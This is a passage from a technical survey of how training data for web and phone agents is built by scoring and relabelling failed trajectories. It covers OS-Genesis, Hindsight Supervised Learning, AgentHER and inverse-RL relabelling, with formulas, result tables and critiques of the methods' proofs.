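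The failed dark-theme attempt could reasonably get a 3, because it made some progress and ended in a loop, or a 1, because the app had no dark theme. This ambiguity probably matters most for impossible tasks, which are the particular risk of extrapolating tasks from single interactions. Even so, GPT-4o and humans rank trajectories in roughly the same order.

Trajectories average 5.6 steps on phones and 4.5 on the web, so the three screens cover roughly half to two-thirds of a typical one. GPT-4o has only the text for earlier steps, so, like BAGEL's filter, it may not see the page that shows whether a mug was the cheapest.

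The screenshots may not show the final result either. The example scoring script from OS-Copilot sends the screens captured before each of the last three actions. If the last action is the tap on "Dark", GPT-4o receives a screen on which the light theme is still active, plus a text summary of what the tap did. This doesn't happen when the recording ends with a separate action that declares the task finished, because the screen before that action shows the result.

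### How the scores affect training

Sun and colleagues object to the yes-or-no filtering in methods like BAGEL, because incomplete trajectories make up a large share of the data and often contain useful exploration of the interface. They keep every trajectory and draw training examples in proportion to the scores:

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of trajectory $\tau_i$, and $N$ is the number of trajectories. For three trajectories with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the scores add up to 9:

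| Score | Chance of being drawn | Chance if only perfect scores counted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/9, or 56% | 100% |
| 3 | 3/9, or 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 1/9, or 11% | 0% |

So one draw in nine is a trajectory that failed completely. Scores range from 1 to 5, so every trajectory can be drawn, and the best is at most five times as likely to be drawn as the worst. The gap is usually smaller. If half of a dataset succeeded with a score of 5 and the other half failed with a score of 3, failures would make up 37.5% of the draws, compared with 50% without scores.

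On average, this sampling has the same effect as multiplying each trajectory's training loss by its score. All the scores are positive, so a low score makes the model imitate a trajectory less often but never teaches it to avoid those actions. In the paper's comparison with training that ignored the scores, this sampling helped mainly on tasks that require planning.

### The two training losses

Sun and colleagues fine-tune small open models that accept images, mostly on about 1,000 trajectories, and their agents generally beat ones trained on task-first data. They use two losses. At each step, the trajectory contains the screen $o_t$, the history of earlier steps $c_t$, a sentence $\ell_t$ that describes the next step, and the action $a_t$. With $g$ for the high-level instruction, the planning loss is:

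$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\sum_t \log\big[\,p_\theta(\ell_t \mid o_t, g, c_t)\; p_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g, c_t, \ell_t)\,\big]$$

The model has to decide what to do next and then do it. For the dark-theme task, the first training example would contain the notes screen and the instruction, and the correct output would be "Open the dropdown menu" followed by a click at the right place.

The action loss leaves out the planning:

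$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, c_t, \ell_t)$$

This time the model is given "Open the dropdown menu" and only has to find the menu and click it. The paper's text also lists the high-level instruction as an input for this loss, but the formula and the training prompt for websites omit it.

The omission makes a failed attempt much less harmful for the action loss. A step labeled "Scroll down" that scrolls down is a correct example even if the larger task was impossible. The example is wrong only if the action doesn't match its label, such as when the agent meant to tap "Settings" but hit the option next to it.

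The planning loss has no such protection. In the failed dark-theme attempt, the first two steps teach the model something useful, but the rest teach it to keep scrolling when it can't find a setting. If the agent had given up and declared the task finished, the model would also learn to stop on that screen. The score of 3 applies equally to every step of the trajectory, so it doesn't separate the useful steps from the others. The argument that failures contain useful exploration is therefore convincing for the action loss, but only for some steps in the planning loss.

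### What later methods changed

*CUA-Universe* (2026) also builds tasks from operations found during exploration, but before any full attempt, an agent briefly interacts with the application to check that the instruction is feasible, unambiguous and not already satisfied. The method revises or discards instructions that fail. These checks would probably catch the missing dark theme. They would also catch a task to switch on a dark theme that was already on, which an agent could "complete" by doing nothing.

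*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from successful trajectories that people have checked, and uses a model to propose new tasks from screens partway through. If the agent drifts from its task, for example by choosing font size 19 instead of 20, a model changes the instruction to match what the agent did. Another model then writes a final description of the whole trajectory, and a verifier discards failed trajectories. *ANCHOR* also removes individual steps that don't fit the task, which OS-Genesis can't do with its single score.

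On desktops that researchers control, a program can sometimes check the result. *OS-Helix* (2026) briefly explores an application, proposes a task and then creates a separate check of the final state, using files where possible. The check can be a program, a model's judgment of the screen, or both.

Other methods that build on OS-Genesis go back to describing several steps at once. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) gives GPT-4o an entire random walk through a phone app and asks for the task behind it. Shao and colleagues pick out a coherent stretch of exploration, write an instruction for it, and have an agent follow the instruction from the same starting screen. If the new attempt reproduces less than 70% of the original actions, a model adds missing details to the instruction and the agent tries again. OS-Genesis can't use this check on its high-level tasks because it has no completed run for comparison.

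## Can failed attempts at given tasks be relabelled too?

OS-Genesis keeps a failed attempt paired with its original instruction. The alternative is to change the instruction to match what the agent achieved, as Hindsight Experience Replay did for robots. Attempts at given tasks are probably better suited to this than free exploration, because an agent pursuing a goal is more likely to do something a user would ask for.

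In a typical case from *SE-GA* (2026), a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the agent was told to look up the next MLB game on BBC Sports and then create a reminder in Microsoft To Do, and it failed. The method reduced the instruction to finding the game through the site's search bar, which the agent could do.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that Hindsight Experience Replay assumes each state achieves exactly one goal. But an attempt on a website can achieve several things or nothing. Hindsight Supervised Learning and AgentHER, the two main methods that fine-tune agents on relabelled attempts, handle this differently.

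### Listing every goal the agent reached

Hindsight Supervised Learning, or HSL, is the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Spinning Straw into Gold*. It runs alongside ordinary training.

1. The agent, a small model (Llama 3.2 1B), attempts instructions from the training set.
2. A labelling model (Llama 3.3 70B) reads each finished trajectory and lists every goal that the agent achieved, whether or not it achieved the assigned one. If the list is empty, HSL discards the trajectory.
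3. HSL cuts the trajectory at the step where each goal first came true, so three goals yield three demonstrations of different lengths.
4. For each demonstration, the labelling model marks every action as relevant to the new goal or not.
5. The agent trains on these demonstrations together with ordinary correct ones, and then makes new attempts.

In one episode of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent was told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. Instead, it took a mug from the coffee machine and put it in the fridge. The labelling model wrote a new instruction, "put a mug on a fridge", and the failed attempt became a demonstration of that task.

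HSL can cut an episode at any step, whereas NNetNav checks at every fourth action, so HSL shouldn't produce demonstrations that stop halfway through a form. HSL also holds only 100 relabelled demonstrations at a time and adds the results of 18 new attempts after every training step, so the agent imitates demonstrations drawn from its own recent behavior.

The labelling model's job is easier than it would be on a real website, because its prompt describes the valid goals. ALFWorld has six types of goal, such as putting an object somewhere or heating it first. In PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, the labelling model doesn't infer the goal, because the environment's text states which item the agent made. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) notes that HSL works mainly with such predefined goals. Li and colleagues acknowledge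 this limitation, and suggest deriving the set of goals from real user instructions where none is defined.

### Masking detours and weighting demonstrations

Suppose a user asks for a red mug under 10 dollars. The agent opens the page of a lamp by mistake, goes back, searches for "mug", opens a blue mug for 12 dollars and adds it to the cart. The label "Add the blue mug to my cart" is accurate, but the visit to the lamp doesn't belong in a demonstration of it. HSL leaves such actions in the recording and drops them from the training loss:

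$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relabelled}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{<t}, o_t, \hat g)$$

Here $T$ is the number of actions in the demonstration, $\hat g$ is the new instruction, and $z_t$ is 1 for a relevant action and 0 for an irrelevant one. The agent learns what to do after opening the lamp page without learning to open it. Masking can't undo side effects, such as a lamp left in the cart.

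Easy goals also come up by accident far more often than hard ones. To stop them from dominating, HSL draws each demonstration with a probability proportional to a weight:

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n$$

The number of relevant actions, $n$, is a proxy for difficulty, and the ratio $n/T$ measures how direct the route was. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so a demonstration with 12 relevant actions out of 15 has a weight of $0.8^{0.8} \times 12$, or about 10.

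| Demonstration | Relevant actions | All actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no detours | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Long, few detours | 12 | 15 | 10.0 |
| Long, many detours | 12 | 40 | 4.6 |
| Short task, many detours | 3 | 40 | 0.4 |

The agent sees the long, direct demonstration about three times as often as the short one. The long demonstration with many detours also gets more weight than the short, perfect one, which is reasonable only if the mask works. The weight depends heavily on the relevance marks. If a lenient labelling model wrongly marked all 40 actions in the third row as relevant, the mask would no longer exclude the detours, and the weight would rise from 4.6 to 40, so the agent would see the demonstration almost nine times as often.

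The full loss gives relabelled demonstrations a weight of 0.3 and ground-truth demonstrations, the correct ones that come with the benchmark, a weight of 0.7. HSL therefore supplements the ground-truth demonstrations, which Li and colleagues say it needs for stable training.

### The theorem behind HSL

Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the trained agent can be from an optimal one. Let $x$ be a situation, consisting of an instruction, the history so far and the current observation. The bound involves three policies.

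- $\pi_\theta$ is the trained agent.
- $\pi^*$ is the optimal agent, or expert.
- $\pi_H$ is the "hindsight expert", an imaginary agent that acts in each situation as the relabelled demonstrations do.

Each policy meets situations with its own frequencies, written $\rho_\theta$, $\rho^*$ and $\rho_H$. The quantity to bound, $\Delta(\theta)$, is the average distance between the action probabilities of the trained agent and those of the expert, in the situations that the trained agent gets into. It ranges from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for no overlap. The theorem is:

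$$\Delta(\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)\right] \;+\; C_T\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_H}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\|\pi_\theta)\right]} \;+\; C_T\,\delta_E$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduces it. The agent is close to the expert if it fits both the ground-truth and the relabelled demonstrations, and if the relabelled ones are close to what an expert would do. The factor $C_T = 2(T-1)$ reflects how early mistakes lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes.

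The coverage ratio $\kappa$ measures whether the relabelled data reaches the situations that an expert visits:

$$\kappa = \max_{x} \frac{\rho^*(x)}{\rho_H(x)}$$

If a situation makes up 10% of the expert's steps and 2% of the relabelled data, its ratio is 5, and $\kappa$ is the largest such ratio over all situations. If the relabelled data never reaches a situation that the expert visits, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen, which is a strong assumption because a situation includes the instruction, so every kind of task has to come up by accident. In ALFWorld, tasks of examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled demonstrations. An agent trained with HSL and 800 ground-truth demonstrations succeeded at only 55% of these tasks, its lowest rate for any type of goal.

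The last term, $\delta_E$, is the suboptimality of the relabelled data, or how far the hindsight expert's actions are from the expert's own in the situations that the expert visits. Detours raise it, which is the argument for masking. The theorem doesn't require correct labels, but wrong ones also raise $\delta_E$, because a goal counts as achieved whenever the labelling model marks it as achieved.

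This penalty is so large that the bound is useful only as a guide to design. ALFWorld allows 40 steps, so $C_T$ is 78. Since $\Delta$ can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if $\delta_E$ is below about 0.013, and a demonstration that a small model produced by accident is unlikely to be that close to optimal.

The proof also has a gap. It replaces a square root in the first term with a linear expression plus 1/4, then drops the 1/4 because it doesn't affect training. Dropping it is fine for choosing a loss, but 1/4 is a lot to leave out of a bound on a quantity between 0 and 1. Keeping the square root would avoid the problem.

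More important, the proof passes through a simpler bound, which is $1 + C_T$ times the average distance between the agent and the expert in the situations the expert encounters. Enough ground-truth demonstrations could shrink that distance to zero without any relabelled data, whereas the theorem's bound would still contain $C_T\,\delta_E$. Using relabelled data can therefore help only when correct demonstrations are scarce. A corollary in the paper shows that if two agents fit the ground-truth demonstrations equally well, the one that fits the relabelled data better has a lower upper bound. This doesn't show that it is closer to the expert.

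### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested HSL on ALFWorld, PlanCraft and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent has ten steps to find and buy a product matching a description. One baseline is a version of BAGEL in which the small agent generates trajectories, the 70B model labels and filters them once, and the agent trains on the resulting fixed dataset. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response over another, here a correct demonstration over the agent's own failed attempt. The ALFWorld and PlanCraft figures are success rates in percent, and the WebShop figure is a score out of 100 for how well the purchase matches the request. ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over three training runs, while PlanCraft figures come from one.

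| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on ground truth | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| The same, plus the agent's own successes | 69.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
| The same, plus demonstrations by the 70B model | 80.7 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| The same, plus BAGEL data | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
| The same, plus HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
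| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO plus HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

With only 800 ground-truth demonstrations, HSL raised success in new ALFWorld rooms from 55.2% to 83.6%, which is better than fine-tuning without HSL on the full set of more than 3,200.

The result for WebShop, the only web benchmark of the three, is much weaker. HSL added 3.9 points to fine-tuning and 1.0 to DPO, and DPO alone did better than fine-tuning with HSL. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop episodes ending with one purchase, so that each attempt can achieve only one goal. That is plausible, and an agent on a real shopping site could achieve more goals by accident. But the experiments don't show that HSL would help there, where nobody can give the labelling model a list of valid goals.

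In one ablation, HSL relabelled only failed attempts, and only with the last goal achieved, much as HIGhER did. With 800 ground-truth demonstrations, this variant reached 67.9% in new rooms, well above the 55.2% for plain fine-tuning. With the full set it reached 70.2%, below plain fine-tuning's 78.4% in a single run and 75.9% on average. The shortfall could partly be chance, because plain fine-tuning's score varies by about 4 points between runs, but there is no sign of a benefit. Li and colleagues explain that a better agent fails less and so leaves fewer failures to relabel. Once the agent is competent, most of HSL's benefit seems to come from goals the agent reaches in passing, including during successful attempts.

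Masking mattered most for the weaker agent. Without it, the agent with 800 demonstrations reached 58.2% in new rooms, barely better than with no relabelled data.

The experiments also partly support the claim that labelling is easier than acting. The 70B model completed 34% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones when it acted itself, while 90% of a sample of its labels were correct. The comparison somewhat favors labelling, since the labelling model only has to recognize things that happened, and most of those were easy. Labelling is also slow, taking 62 of the roughly 98 seconds in each training step.

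### AgentHER's four stages

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses only old failed runs. It gives each run one new instruction and needs no new interaction. Each run passes through four stages.

1. A failure detector assigns one of six failure types, such as an incomplete task or a violated constraint. It also judges whether the run contains anything worth saving, and gives it a weight from 0 to 1 that is lower for worse mistakes. Runs below 0.3 drop out.
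2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent actually found or did, using only facts from the observations.
3. A labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, receives this list and the original instruction as a guide to style. It writes a new instruction and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5, a second model judges the new instruction against the trajectory. The labelling model has up to three tries.
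4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training data for fine-tuning and for preference training.

In Ding's main example, the agent had to find copper wire suppliers that charge under 5 dollars per kilogram and accept orders below 100 kilograms. No supplier it found met both conditions, and it recommended MicroMetals at 5.30 dollars with a minimum order of 10 kilograms. The new instruction was to compare suppliers by price and minimum order, and to report the price of the one with the lowest minimum. The agent's answer is correct for that. (Ding presents this as a run on WebArena, although it consists of open web searches, which WebArena's copied sites don't offer.)

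The process is cheap, at about 3 dollars in model fees for 3,000 failed runs.

### What the two judges guarantee

Ding counts a new goal as valid if the observations support every factual claim that the instruction implies and a model judge is sufficiently confident that the trajectory satisfies the instruction. The first condition excludes little, because requests make few factual claims. "Buy the cheapest mug", for example, implies little more than that the shop sells mugs. Validity therefore depends mostly on the judge's approval, so a label can meet Ding's definition and still be wrong. Ding also proves that with a perfect judge every accepted pair of instruction and trajectory is a correct demonstration, but this follows almost directly from the definition of a perfect judge.

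One of the two judges is the labelling model itself, which scores its own instruction in the same response. Only the other judge is independent: a separate call to a language model in the first version of the paper, and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, in the revised version.

Ding writes that AgentHER accepts a label only if both judges agree, but the published algorithm has an exception. If no attempt passes both, it accepts the best candidate whose confidence was at least 0.4 but below the usual threshold of 0.5, without running the second judge on it. An instruction that the labelling model scored 0.45 can therefore be accepted, while one that it scored 0.6 and the second judge rejected can't. Ding doesn't report how many pairs entered the data this way. Human raters found errors in only 2 to 3% of the labels that passed both judges, but the pairs accepted under the exception may well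 be worse.

Two different models can also approve the same mistake. In an example from the revised version, the user asked which of their open issues on a GitLab project had not been updated for 30 days, and asked for the labels. The agent opened a list of 11 open issues, applied a filter that returned the 8 recently updated ones, and reported 8 open issues, none of them stale. Ding classifies this as a search with an empty result. But 11 minus 8 leaves 3 issues that the agent should have reported.

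The new instruction was to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the page with the 11 issues had all of this information. The agent's answer wrongly gave a total of 8 and listed neither labels nor dates. A model trained on this pair learns to visit the right page and then answer incorrectly. The judges apparently checked whether the information appeared somewhere in the trajectory, which is an easier test than whether the user received it.

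### One trajectory with two instructions

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that an agent imitating relabelled attempts learns what its actions achieved, but not that they were unsuitable for the original goal. AgentHER's preference data is one way to use that missing information.

DPO normally compares two trajectories for one instruction. Let $s(g,\tau)$ be how much more probable the trained model makes a trajectory than a reference model does, on a logarithmic scale:

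$$s(g,\tau) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid g) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid g)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ below is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Standard DPO trains on a better trajectory $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$. AgentHER keeps the trajectory fixed and compares the new instruction $\hat g$ with the original $g$, multiplied by the weight $w$ from the failure detector:

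$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(g,\tau^+) - s(g,\tau^-)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AgentHER}} = -w\,\log \sigma\big(s(\hat g,\tau) - s(g,\tau)\big)$$

Ding states that the usual derivation carries over, but one step fails. In standard DPO, the reward of a trajectory equals $s(g,\tau)$ plus an unknown term that depends only on the instruction. This term cancels when both trajectories share an instruction, but not when their instructions differ. The AgentHER loss is still sensible, since it makes the trajectory more likely under the instruction that fits it, but it doesn't have the usual interpretation as learning a reward from preferences.

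In practice, the loss can also fall just by making the whole trajectory less likely under the original instruction. In the copper example, this discourages the agent from searching for bulk copper prices when somebody asks for copper wire suppliers, even though an ideal agent could have made the same searches and then reported that no supplier met both conditions. Only the last step deserved a penalty, and the loss doesn't single it out. Even so, Ding reports that leaving out the preference data lowered success by 2.4 points, so on balance the data appears to help.

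### Success rates on WebArena and ToolBench

For WebArena, Ding collected 3,000 failed runs by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 500 successful ones. In the first version of the paper, the failures and the test came from the same 812 tasks, so the trained models might have gained from knowing the pages. The revised version sets aside 200 tasks for testing. These are its results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

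| Training data or method | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| ETO (DPO that prefers successes to failures) | 21.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (stored summaries of successes) | 22.4% |
| AgentHER, labelling model's own score only | 25.7% |
| AgentHER, two judges | 26.5% |

The gain over training on successes alone is 8.7 points, only slightly less than the 8.9 in the first version, so overlap between the tasks explains little of it. The held-out tasks still run on copied sites that the relabelled runs had visited, which probably helps. AgentHER also trains on more data, adding over 2,000 relabelled runs to the 500 successes. More data alone doesn't account for the gain, because training on the same failures with their original instructions did worse than training on the successes.

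ToolBench tests whether agents can call the right programming interfaces for a request, and Ding draws training and test tasks from its separate official splits. In the first version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.2% when trained on successes alone and 72.9% with AgentHER, while larger models gained about 8 points. A model trained only on WebArena data scored 66.6% on ToolBench with relabelled failures and 57.1% without them. This is the best evidence that relabelled runs teach something more general than the layout of particular pages.

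As in HSL, failures become less useful as the agent improves. Ding repeated the process with failures from the newly trained model, and success on the original WebArena test rose from 27.8% to 29.4% and then 29.9%. The share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 73% to 68%. Many failures remained at 30% success, but they were harder cases with less usable material.

### Changing the steps as well

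AgentHER and HSL leave the recorded actions unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) presents ECHO, which changes them too. A language model reads a finished attempt, lists goals that it could infer how to reach, and writes a short plan for each. ECHO stores the plans as text for the agent's later prompts and doesn't train on them. If two plans have the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

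In one episode the agent failed to pick up a grey key in a simulated set of rooms, but it passed a grey star on the way. ECHO generated a plan for fetching the star. The agent had never picked the star up, so the plan is an extrapolation, as in OS-Genesis, rather than a relabelled success. When Hu and colleagues gave 40 of ECHO's plans to an agent, it reached the goal with 34 of them. Two of the other plans contained impossible steps, and the agent didn't follow the remaining four.

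ECHO's average reward in these rooms was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory and 42% higher than that of the next best method. The setting suits ECHO because objects stay in the same places between tasks and every goal is to pick something up. In a simulated company where the agent answers questions by messaging colleagues, ECHO sent about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory, but its accuracy was 4.6% below that of Reflexion, a method that stores general notes on what to do better.

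*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani et al., 2025) describes a system that builds a written knowledge base for agents on desktop, customer-service and spreadsheet tasks. A model writes a task that a failed run would have solved, and the agent tests this new label by attempting the task from the start, as in BAGEL. It succeeds about half the time. In the other cases, either the label must have been wrong or the agent had done something by accident that it couldn't repeat. A method that relabels a recording without another attempt can't tell these cases apart and would keep any that its judges approved.

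The alternative to relabelling is to have a model explain what went wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, using agents that stored lessons only from failed attempts, on ALFWorld, WebShop, WebArena and a customer-service benchmark. The lessons often helped the agent when it retried the failed task, but rarely on new tasks. In four of five setups, agents given only hand-checked lessons scored no better on new tasks than agents given none. Learning from successful trajectories helped considerably more.

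This supports the idea of turning failures into positive examples, although Zhao and colleagues didn't relabel any goals and their successes were real. Their results are also a reason for caution about the models that do the labelling. In 20 to 44% of the updates they inspected, the model treated steps that contributed to the failure as good practice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they inspected, the figure was still 20 to 32%.

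## In what sense does a relabelled trajectory define a reward?

A program that checks a task can score any attempt at it. WebArena's check for a forum post returns 0 or 1 for every trajectory $\tau$, so it fully defines the reward $r(g, \tau)$ for that instruction $g$. A relabelled trajectory supplies only one value of $r$. If the labelling model writes "Add the blue mug to my cart" for the mug episode, the training data gains one trajectory that should score 1 for this instruction. This example doesn't specify how to score an attempt that ends with a red mug in the cart, or with two blue ones.

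The labelling model also has to choose between instructions, because several are usually true of the same episode. The mug episode satisfies "Open a product page" as well as "Add the blue mug to my cart". Inverse reinforcement learning provides an exact rule for this choice.

### Inferring the goal from the behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behavior the reward, or goal, that would make it sensible. If someone walks past three cafés in the rain and enters a pharmacy, they may have wanted medicine or just shelter. Medicine is the better guess, because any of the cafés would have provided shelter. So a goal explains behavior well if the behavior achieves it and few other behaviors would.

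Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that hindsight relabeling is an inference of this kind. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which an agent with goal $g$ produces a trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$p(\tau \mid g) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(g,\tau)}}{Z(g)}, \qquad Z(g) = \sum_{\tau} p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(g,\tau)}$$

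Here $p_0(\tau)$ is the probability that an agent choosing actions at random would produce $\tau$. (The paper uses only the environment's transition probabilities, which comes to the same thing for episodes of equal length.) The term $Z(g)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal after observing the trajectory:

$$p(g \mid \tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid g)\,p(g)}{p(\tau)} \;\propto\; \frac{p(g)\, e^{r(g,\tau)}}{Z(g)}$$

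The terms $p_0(\tau)$ and $p(\tau)$ drop out because they are the same for every goal. This leaves the prior $p(g)$ (how common the goal is), the reward of the trajectory under that goal, and $Z(g)$.

For a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't, the reward can be 0 for success and $-\infty$ for failure, so that $e^{r}$ is 1 or 0. Then $Z(g)$ is simply the share of random episodes that satisfy the goal. Suppose half of random episodes in the shop open a product page, and 1 in 100 puts the blue mug in the cart. An episode that does both gets these probabilities:

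| Assumptions | Weight of "Open a product page" | Weight of "Add the blue mug to my cart" | Probability of the mug label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 | 0.98 |
| Users want the product page nine times in ten | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 | 0.85 |
| Equal priors, no division by $Z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Nine times in ten, no division by $Z$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

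An agent trying only to open a product page would rarely end up with the blue mug in its cart. The easier label, opening a product page, is more probable only if users ask for that more than 50 times as often as they ask for the mug to be added to the cart, and what real users ask for is a separate empirical question. Without $Z$, the label would depend only on the prior and not on what the agent specifically achieved.

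### Why relabeling is the same inference

Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn many tasks at once. Its ideal training data would contain goals in the right proportions, each with the trajectories that the model above assigns to it. Reinforcement learning approaches this ideal by keeping the goals fixed and improving the trajectories. Relabeling keeps the trajectories fixed and improves the goals. For one fixed trajectory, the best distribution over labels, $q(g \mid \tau)$, is the one that maximizes

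$$\sum_g q(g \mid \tau)\,\big[\,r(g,\tau) + \log p(g) - \log Z(g) - \log q(g \mid \tau)\,\big]$$

The last term favors spreading the probability over several labels. The solution is the posterior $p(g \mid \tau)$ from the previous formula, so the best way to relabel is inverse reinforcement learning.

Hindsight Experience Replay is a special case. If the goal is a final position, the trajectory satisfies exactly one goal, and every other goal has a reward of $-\infty$. The posterior therefore gives that goal a probability of 1, whatever the prior and $Z$ are, so relabeling for robots could ignore both terms. They matter when goals overlap, as requests in ordinary language nearly always do.

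Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that data relabelled this way is never further from the ideal than the original data, and that relabeling has no effect once the agent is optimal. This fits the results of HSL and AgentHER, where failures became less useful as the agent improved. But the proof assumes the exact posterior and a known reward. It also compares the new label with the goal the agent was given, and an agent exploring freely has no such goal.

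One of their experiments tested whether $Z$ matters by adding a constant to the reward for one of a simulated cheetah's running tasks. Without $Z$, the method gave that task's label to far too many trajectories, and an agent that imitated the relabelled data did much worse. With $Z$, the constant made no difference, because it multiplies $e^{r}$ and $Z$ by the same factor.

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, use a more practical approximation. A goal suits a trajectory if the trajectory does better at it than the agent's $N$ most recent trajectories did:

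$$\hat P(\tau, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\,r(g,\tau) \ge r(g,\tau_j)\,\}$$

The method tries a random selection of goals and picks the one with the highest $\hat P$. This isn't enough for yes-or-no goals, because a success is at least as good as every other attempt, so both mug labels score 1. The method breaks such ties by subtracting the current agent's expected reward for each goal. With rewards of 1 and 0, and an agent that opens a product page half of the time but gets the blue mug into the cart 1% of the time, the differences are 0.5 and 0.99, so the method again picks the more specific label. On simulated navigation and robot tasks, the method reached better final performance than the baselines with as little as 20% of their interactions.

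Both approaches need a function that computes $r(g,\tau)$ for any candidate goal. Robot simulators provide one, but ordinary websites don't. The approaches infer which of many known rewards a trajectory fits, so relabeling doesn't create a reward where there wasn't one. On the web, the labelling model chooses $g$, and a judge, if there is one, assigns $r$.

### What a prompted labelling model computes

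BAGEL's labelling model, $p_{\text{label}}(g \mid \tau)$, has the same form as the posterior because it is a distribution over instructions for a given trajectory, but it doesn't calculate the posterior's three parts separately. Its prior is whatever its training text and prompt make likely, and it judges the fit between instruction and trajectory from the recording. None of BAGEL, NNetNav, OS-Genesis, HSL or AgentHER estimates $Z$ from how often other episodes satisfy the same instruction.

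Some prompts discourage easy labels indirectly. BAGEL's prompt requires every action to contribute to the instruction, which rules out "Open a product page" for an episode that went on to the cart. Ding has AgentHER's labelling model match the complexity of the original instruction. HSL lists every goal the agent achieved instead of choosing one, then samples longer tasks more often. If "Open a product page" takes one relevant action and the cart task takes four, with no detours, HSL samples the cart task four times as often, whereas the posterior with equal priors favours it 50 to 1. Length is also only a rough proxy for rarity, since a click on an obscure link is short but rare.

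Estimating $Z$ directly would probably be affordable. A team could have a judge score each label against 100 other episodes from the same site, which would take about a million calls for NNetNav's roughly 10,000 demonstrations. Ding paid about 3 dollars for the 10,000 or so calls that AgentHER needed to relabel 3,000 runs, so at similar prices the estimate would cost roughly 300 dollars. It would be crude, because a goal achieved in 1 of every 100 episodes would be missing from a sample of 100 more than a third of the time. But it would still distinguish "Open a product page" from "Add the blue mug to my cart".

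Dividing by $Z$ can give too much weight to labels that are probably false. Suppose "Buy the cheapest mug" is true of 1 in 1,000 random episodes, and the judge assigns a 10% probability that this episode satisfies it. Its weight is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. "Add the blue mug to my cart" is certainly true of this episode and true of 1 in 100 random episodes, so its weight is 1 / 0.01, which is also 100. The two labels get the same weight because the probably false one describes a rarer outcome. Dividing by $Z$ is safe only after a strict check that the trajectory satisfies the instruction.

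### When the agent had no purpose

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent was trying to achieve something. An agent exploring a website may not have been, and Murty and colleagues describe NNetNav's actions as the result of "undirected exploration". Rare achievements are then much weaker evidence of a purpose. Suppose 90% of episodes are aimless and the other 10% each pursue one of 1,000 equally common goals. If 1 in 100 aimless episodes satisfies any given goal by accident, an aimless episode will satisfy about ten goals. An episode that satisfies ten goals still has only a 10% probability of having had a purpose.

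The labels can still be useful. If the mug is in the cart, the episode shows a way to put it there, whether or not the agent meant to. The agent's lack of intent causes other problems.

With a reward of 0 or $-\infty$, a 40-step route to the cart scores the same as a direct one, so the inference doesn't show how good the actions were. An agent that wanted the mug would have taken a fairly direct route, but an explorer has no reason to. NNetNav therefore rewrites its actions, and HSL masks some of its own. If the reward subtracted a small amount for each step, detours would be evidence against a label, but the web methods don't use such a reward.

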